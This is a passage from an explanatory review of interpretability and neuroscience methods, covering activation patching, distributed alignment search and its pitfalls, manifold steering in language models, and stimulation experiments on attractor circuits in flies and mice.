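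Swapping single units between responses of the same class almost guarantees that some of the results will fall outside that class. Suppose the class fills a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this.

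Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods of editing activity in language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activity with a reconstruction from a dictionary of features, and swapping learned subspaces. With each method, the edited activity differed from natural activity by more than natural samples differed from one another.

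Unnatural activity can be harmless. If an intervention changes activity only along directions that don't affect later layers, it can't affect the output. Combinations of values that never occur together naturally can also be harmless, for instance if later layers depend only on whether each value is positive or negative.

An edit is harmful when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network that outputs "A" when the total activity of three rectified linear units is above zero. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative.

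| Input to the units | Type | Third unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | Natural A | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | Natural A | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | Natural B | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | Natural B | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | First B after the edit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | Second B after the edit | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit adds the difference between the averages of A and B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). It changes both B responses to "A", as intended. But the first B response changes only because of the third unit, which contributes nothing to any natural response.

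Such an edit can also have effects that appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network with a third possible answer, "C", a separate signal represents the context. The edited response still gives "A" when the signal is 0.5, but at 0.9 it gives "C", which the unedited response would not. A researcher who tested only the first context would miss this.

A possible safeguard is to move the edited activity to the nearest weighted average of natural A responses, but this can fail too, because an average of natural responses isn't necessarily natural. In this network, the safeguard moves the activity to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the third unit falls silent and the answer is no longer "A". Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the edit worked through an unnatural pathway. But that point is exactly the average of the two natural A responses, so the network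 doesn't classify even their average as A.

Another approach is to train the edit to stay close to natural activity. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to distributed alignment search, which learns which part of the activity to swap. The penalty pulls the edited activity towards the average of natural responses that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small penalties brought edited activity closer to natural activity without reducing the share of swaps that gave the predicted answer.

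In an artificial task with ten classes, training with a form of this penalty alone reduced the distance to natural activity from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Grant and colleagues then trained swaps on one group of classes and tested them on another. Swaps that had stayed closer to natural activity in training worked better on the new classes, and the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. This is evidence that unnatural activity causes practical problems, although the setting was very simple. They also caution that staying closer to natural activity lowers the risk of switching on hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

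The Othello network's success on impossible boards shows why researchers shouldn't reject every unnatural edit. A random malfunction would be very unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves, so confirming a precise prediction about a complex output is much better evidence than seeing one answer change to another.

### Components that compensate for damage

The problems so far mostly make a property look more important than it is, while compensation makes it look less important. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and a backup adds 2.5 only when the first is missing. Removing the first component alone lowers the score by only 0.5, and removing the backup alone has no effect, but removing both lowers it by 3.

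*Causal Interventions*, a set of online notes, recommends paired interventions that remove the suspected backup along with the target. It also recommends comparing removal with restoration, in which the researcher puts a component's normal activity back into a run that has gone wrong and checks whether the answer recovers. A claim is stronger if both kinds of evidence support it.

Removing components in pairs can rule out only the backups that the researcher chooses to test. Testing every pair in a large model takes a lot of computation, and it can still miss a function shared by three or more components.

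### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search matches a network's activity to the variables of a proposed algorithm by learning a rotation. But the general definition of such a match doesn't require a rotation, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map from activity to variables can be any reversible function.

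They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
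- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for modern networks. They also prove that, ignoring rounding errors, transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly meet the second condition before training.

The proof works because an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm's variable itself, so the network doesn't have to. Take the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". A proposed algorithm first records whether the person giving the mango was named first or second, then chooses the other name. Because each sentence produces unique activity, the map can identify the sentence, look up the variable's value, and store it in one coordinate. After a swap changes that coordinate, the reverse map selects activity that makes the network output the other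 name.

The researchers trained maps of increasing complexity, because a theorem that such maps exist doesn't show that a computer can learn them. They used this sentence task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialized models of every size. The largest model could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training.

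More flexible maps can also change conclusions about where a network stores information. In another test, on a small three-layer network that checks whether two pairs of items are alike, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. This suggests that the relevant variables are harder to reach there. With nonlinear maps, the difference disappeared.

For one algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, swaps gave the predicted answer only about half the time, even with a nonlinear map. When the researchers trained this map on 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% accuracy on those examples, but with 1.28 million it stayed at or below 55%, even on the training data. The map the theorem describes was probably too complicated for their method to fit on that many inputs.

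### What restrictions on the map restore

Requiring a linear map removes most of the problem. In the sentence task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's accuracy. But they sometimes did better than the model, so even a linear map may supply part of the answer. A linear map will also miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly.

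Testing on new material is another useful restriction. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but contained names from the training set. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained one, nonlinear maps still matched perfectly and linear maps fairly well. The earlier success on random weights therefore seems to have depended on reusing names from the training set.

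Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, the same problem that control tasks were meant to address for ordinary probes. Their result is a weaker objection to edits based on a probe trained only to predict a property, because such a probe is never trained on the network's answers and so can't learn to produce the desired ones.

### Controls for a careful study

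Each of these problems suggests a check that researchers can run and report alongside the main result.

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare with equally large edits along random directions | Any large disturbance has a similar effect |
| Report completeness and selectivity at several strengths, with several non-target properties | The edit misses its target or changes too much |
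| Balance known correlations in the data used to design the edit | The edit targets a mixture of properties |
| Test the parts of a swapped direction separately | The effect depends on a dormant pathway |
| Measure the distance from natural activity and list units that only the edit switches on | The edit uses a pathway that is normally silent |
| Remove suspected backups together with the target | Another component hides the effect |
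| Repeat the search on an untrained network and test on new names or objects | The map, not the network, does the computation |

An edited response's distance from natural activity is hard to interpret alone, because some of it may be harmless. Grant and colleagues suggest finding the natural responses closest to the edited one and fitting a flat surface through them. The divergence is the part of the edited response that lies off this surface. If adding it to natural responses leaves the output unchanged, it is probably harmless for claims about the network's overall behaviour. It could still matter for claims about what happens in a particular layer.

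They also recommend repeating edits in different contexts, since an edit that looks safe in one may change the answer in another. Testing every context is infeasible, so this check can find hidden effects but can't prove there are none.

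## Moving activity along a measured shape, in brains and in models

An edit that pushes activity outside its natural range may work through a pathway that the system does not normally use. Researchers can reduce this risk by first measuring the shape of the natural activity and then moving activity along that shape. They have done this in flies, mice and language models.

### Why the direction of a push matters

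Neuroscientists could change behaviour by stimulating neurons long before they could measure such shapes. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) trained monkeys to report which of two opposite directions a field of dots was moving in. On some trials they passed a weak current through an electrode in MT, a motion-sensitive area of visual cortex where neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to similar directions. The current made the monkeys more likely to choose the direction to which the stimulated neurons responded most strongly.

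The result was easy to interpret because the current roughly imitated the effect of real motion. This was possible only because neighbouring neurons in MT respond to similar motion. Where neighbouring neurons respond to different stimuli, a current activates a mixture of cells that might never otherwise fire together.

Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) turned this concern into a geometric argument. Because neurons' activity is correlated, natural population responses fill only a small part of the space of possible responses, and a perturbation is easier to interpret if it stays within that part. Suppose two neurons always fire at equal rates, so the natural responses lie on a line through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Driving the first neuron alone might move the activity from (1, 1) to (3, 1), which never occurs naturally. This push combines a step of (1, 1) along the line and a step of (1, −1) away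 from it. If behaviour changes, either step could be responsible, and if it doesn't, the connections between the neurons may have cancelled the push before it had any effect.

Pushing activity away from its natural range is still useful for testing attractors directly, because a continuous attractor should pull the activity back to its stable states.

### Overwriting a fly's heading

In the fruit fly, each compass neuron occupies one wedge of a ring-shaped structure, and neighbouring neurons represent neighbouring headings. An experimenter can therefore choose a heading by aiming a laser at one part of the ring. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, did this in flies that were fixed in place but beating their wings. The compass neurons contained a fluorescent indicator of activity and a light-sensitive protein, so the researchers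 could image the whole ring with the laser at normal power and activate a small part of it at higher power.

If the ring is an attractor, a new bump should displace the existing one, persist after the laser is turned off and move only gradually. The researchers tested this in darkness by creating an artificial bump some distance from the existing one. As the new bump grew, the old one faded and disappeared. When the stimulation stopped, the artificial bump settled at a natural height, then either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away.

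Further tests ruled out some other explanations. A strong bump might have suppressed its rival indirectly, by blocking sensory input to the rest of the ring. To test this, the researchers activated two places at once, holding the laser power constant at the first and raising it at the second. Above some threshold, the second bump always suppressed the first, which suggests that the neurons inhibit each other. A simpler "winner-take-all" circuit would also allow only one bump, but its bumps should sometimes vanish or jump to distant places, whereas the real bumps drifted through neighbouring positions.

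The compass neurons also can't just be receiving activity generated elsewhere, because the original bump should then have returned once the laser was off, and it didn't. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Vivek Jayaraman, one of the study's senior researchers, calls the circuit "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

Kim and colleagues also used the laser to investigate the connections between neurons. They compared a model in which each neuron excites only its near neighbours with one in which the interactions extend smoothly round the whole ring. The second model predicts that the bump needs a stronger input to jump farther, but the laser power needed did not differ significantly between jumps of 90° and 180° (p = 0.102). That alone is weak evidence against the second model, since a small experiment can miss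 a real difference. However, the input needed was also smaller than the second model predicted and close to what the first predicted.

The artificial bump did not significantly change the flies' behaviour, so the experiment shows how the ring holds a heading but not that the fly steers by it. The experiment also did not confirm that turning moves the bump, because in darkness the bump seldom followed the flies' attempted turns, perhaps because flies held in place don't get the normal feedback from their balance organs.

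### A line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus

A line attractor can hold activity at any point along a line, so it could store how strong something is. Earlier recordings from the hypothalamus of male mice suggested that one group of neurons stores the intensity of aggression this way. During fights, their activity moved slowly along a line. Recordings alone could not show whether the neurons maintained this activity themselves or followed a slowly changing input.

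In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd and colleagues (2024) found similar dynamics in mice that watched other mice fight. The watching mice had their heads fixed, so the researchers could image individual neurons and activate chosen ones with patterned light. If the circuit is a line attractor, a change in activity along the line should last after the light goes off, and a change away from the line should fade.

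The effects of repeated pulses to neurons that contributed to the line added up, and the activity stayed high between pulses. Pulses to other neurons moved the activity off the line, but it quickly returned. Stimulating single cells showed that neurons contributing to the line influenced one another selectively. These influences were stronger in mice whose activity along the line was more stable.

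This is good evidence that connections between the neurons help maintain the activity. Unlike the fly's ring, the mouse's line is not laid out in the tissue, so the work relied on identifying suitable cells from their activity. The experiment did not test whether moving along the line makes a mouse more aggressive, since a mouse with its head fixed can't attack.

### Changing the picture instead of the activity

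Experimenters rarely have this much control over neurons in the human brain, but they can change what a person sees. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) automates this approach with a system called BrainTRACE, which tests whether a brain region responds to a visual concept or to something that usually accompanies it. For example, a region that responds strongly to pictures of surfing may really be responding to water, people or a particular posture.

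BrainTRACE generates pictures of a concept, edits some of them to remove only that concept, and generates pictures of related things, such as a beach or a wave. A model trained on brain scans predicts how each small block of brain tissue would respond to the pictures. A region passes the test if its predicted response to the concept is stronger than its predicted response to the edited and related pictures that activate it most.

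The researchers tried 260 concepts using one person's data. When they chose regions by the strength of their response, as is standard, 73.4% failed the test and 26.6% passed. When they chose regions by specificity, 23% failed, 38.7% passed, and the system proposed no region for the remaining 38.3%. So about 37% of the regions it did propose still failed (23 out of 61.7).

The tests with edited pictures used only predicted brain responses. In real scans of four people, the researchers compared responses to each concept with responses to related photographs. The average specificity score was 0.71, compared with 0.27 for regions found by an earlier method based on response strength.

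Changing the picture shows what a region responds to, but a spill-over area would pass all of these tests. The edit also changes activity everywhere between the eye and the region, so if the person's behavior changes, we can't tell which area caused it.

### Circles of days and months

Researchers can edit a language model's activity directly. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the activity of two models for features that need more than one dimension. They found that the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and so do the months of the year.

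They then gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days: correct out of 49 | Months: correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 also has the circles but did no better than guessing, which would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. A model can therefore have the circles without being able to do the calculation.

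To test the two models that could answer the questions, the researchers fitted a probe that maps activity at the word for the day or month to a point on a circle. They moved that point to another day or month and set the rest of the activity at that word to its average. In the early layers, this had nearly the same effect as replacing all of the layer's activity at that word with activity from a question about the other day or month. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the information to the end of the question.

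In layer 8 of Mistral, the edit gave the new answer an average lead of 2.58 logits over the original one. A lead of that size makes an answer about 13 times as likely. Using the plane that the original search had found without day labels gave a lead of 2.01, or a factor of about 7.5. However, this plane worked better in other layers. In layer 6 it gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe trained on layer 8 had almost no effect. The probe may have learned directions that matter only in the layer it was trained on.

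Averaging out the rest of the activity prevents any other copy of the original day from interfering. But because of this averaging, the experiment shows only that the circle can supply the day for the model's computation, not that the model normally uses the circle alone.

Engels and colleagues also set Mistral's activity to 2,100 points inside, on and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle, as expected if the model uses the circle like a dial. Many of these points lie outside the activity's natural range, but the answers still followed a predictable pattern, as they did with the impossible Othello boards.

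### The length of a line of text

A curve can also represent a quantity that doesn't repeat. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens, so it has to work out how many characters each one adds. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line has reached 42. The word "tin" and the space before it would bring the total to 46, so the word fits. "Aluminum" and its space would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line.

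Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages traced a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variance, so the model does not store the count along a single direction, even though a linear probe predicts it almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). They explain the curve as a compromise between giving every count a separate direction, which would use up too much of the model's space, and placing all the counts on a straight line, which would not keep them distinct enough.

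The researchers tested these six dimensions in two ways. They removed the leading dimensions from one early layer, and the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. As a control, they removed random dimensions.

In the second test, the researchers changed the model's count in the 42-character example by subtracting the average activity for the original count and adding the average for another. They did this in three early layers, at the last two tokens. Changing activity in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The switch may not happen at exactly the right character, because the model's count is imprecise. Probes trained to identify the count were typically off by about five.

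Gurnee and colleagues also traced how the model uses the curve. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the two differ by a certain amount. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how much room is left on the line. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat plane can separate the words that fit from those that don't. This account helped the researchers find character sequences that disrupt the counting when they appear in the text. The researchers had already studied the mechanism by changing the model's activity, and these sequences test it by changing the input, as in BrainTRACE.

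### Straight and curved paths

Steering with a fixed vector moves activity in a straight line, so it leaves any curve that the natural activity lies on. Suppose the activity for the seven days of the week is evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and we move from Tuesday to Friday. Halfway along the straight line, the activity is between 0.81 and 1.22 from every day, so it is not much closer to any one day than to the others. Halfway along the arc, it is 0.45 from both Wednesday and Thursday, and 2 from Sunday.

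In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one closely matched the true distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the model's activity traced a curve.

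They then tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. The straight path towards 700 produced the right mean but much too wide a spread, whereas the curved path kept the spread close to 100. Interpolating between probes also preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

This model sometimes predicts a wide spread on its own. When the numbers in the list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, its predictions became much more spread out, then took about 300 tokens to settle. The straight path still fails, because it changes the spread when the researcher wanted to change only the mean.

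In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered simple questions about days, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, the researchers averaged the activity in layer 28 and, separately, the probabilities the model gave to the answers. They fitted one smooth curve through the average activities and another through the average probabilities.

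They moved the activity between every pair of answers in 50 steps, along either the fitted curve or a straight line. At each step, they measured how far the model's probabilities were from the nearest point on the curve of natural probabilities, then combined these distances over the path.

| Task | Departure, curved path | Departure, straight path | Distance match, curved | Distance match, straight |
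|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

On average, straight paths departed from natural outputs 2.8 times as much as curved paths. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line it often jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. The last two columns, measured without any edit, show how well distances between average activities correlate with distances along the curve of outputs.

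Part of this advantage follows from the method. The curved path runs through the average natural activity for each answer, and putting natural activity into a late layer should produce nearly natural output. In a more informative reverse test, the researchers chose a path along the curve of outputs and searched for activity that would produce it. The paths they found followed the activity curve better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.78 against 0.23 for letters. The match was weaker for ages (0.47 against 0.24), so the output does not fully determine the path.

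The jumps between days also seem to conflict with the earlier finding that Mistral uses a day's angle to identify it. A straight line between two points on a flat circle passes through the same angles as the arc, in the same order, so a model that used only the angle should produce no jumps. The two studies edited different models at different stages of the calculation, and the curve in Llama's late layer may bend through more than two dimensions.

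Wurgaft and colleagues found the same advantage for curved paths in two other settings. In the first, a language model learned an arbitrary 5 × 5 grid of words from its prompt. Moving the model's activity along a fitted surface changed the row without changing the column, or the reverse. In the second, a small network predicted video of a car in a valley. Curved paths moved the car smoothly, while straight ones produced blurred cars and sudden jumps. The reported correlation of 0.99 between activity and output distances is less impressive in this case, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from distances in the activity.

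The effect of an edit can also depend on the layer where it is made. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fitted a curve for the release years of songs, films and books in Llama 2-7b and added points on it to the model's activity. This moved the model's answers towards the target year. The effect was largest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and was gone by layer 20. The edits barely reduced the model's ability to answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. The experiment did not test edits along a straight line, so it shows that edits based on the curve affect the answers, but not that following the curve works better than following a straight line.

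These studies used concepts with a known order, and in most of them the answer was a point on the curve. The right curve to follow is much less clear for a property like a model's tendency to refuse requests. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need labelled averages or a prescribed order. The method reliably reached the target answers in four arithmetic tasks, but its paths were more natural than the alternatives only when there were few possible answers. *Curveball Steering* (2026) examines a less orderly property, a model's willingness to accept correction. The best steering direction differed substantially between regions of the activity, which helps explain why curved steering worked better in some cases.

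### What brains and networks allow

In an artificial network, researchers can set every number in a layer exactly, leave the earlier layers untouched and repeat the run from the same starting point, whereas no one can return a fly's brain to exactly the same state. Modell's experiment ran each of 1,400 prompts with 2,240 different edits, for a total of about 3.1 million edited runs, and took roughly 100 hours on a graphics processor.

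Stimulation in a brain also spreads. Kim and colleagues made the bump jump using laser spots that each covered a sixteenth of the ring, but activity changed all around the ring because its neurons are connected. Although this spread is a problem for an experimenter who wants to change only one property, it is essential for testing an attractor, where the aim is to see what the circuit does after it is stimulated.

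The experiments on language models replaced activity and read the model's answer, so they show what later layers do with a point on or off the curve, but not whether the model would bring stray activity back to it. The fly and mouse experiments do show how activity behaves after a push, but they don't show that the animal's actions depend on that activity.

### Shapes that still need a test

Recordings of a persistent bump had suggested that the ring's own connections maintain it, and the fly experiment confirmed this. The mouse experiment did the same for a line that researchers had inferred by fitting a model to recorded activity. In the language models, the edits showed that the curves for days and character counts affect the output.

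None of these experiments moved activity around a mammal's head-direction ring or the torus of grid cells. For the ring, one obstacle is finding the cells to target. When the fly study appeared, the Simons Foundation noted that scientists had no definitive evidence of where any ring attractor cells might be in the rat brain.

An experimenter could activate a group of grid cells with similar positions on the torus while the animal sleeps. If the module's own connections maintain the torus, activity in the rest of the module should move to the same position and stay near it after the stimulation ends. If the pattern comes from another area, the activity should return to wherever that area's input puts it. Grid cells with similar positions on the torus are not necessarily close together in the tissue, so the experimenter would have to pick them out individually, as Vinograd and colleagues did.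 The same stimulation in an awake animal could test whether it uses the torus to navigate.
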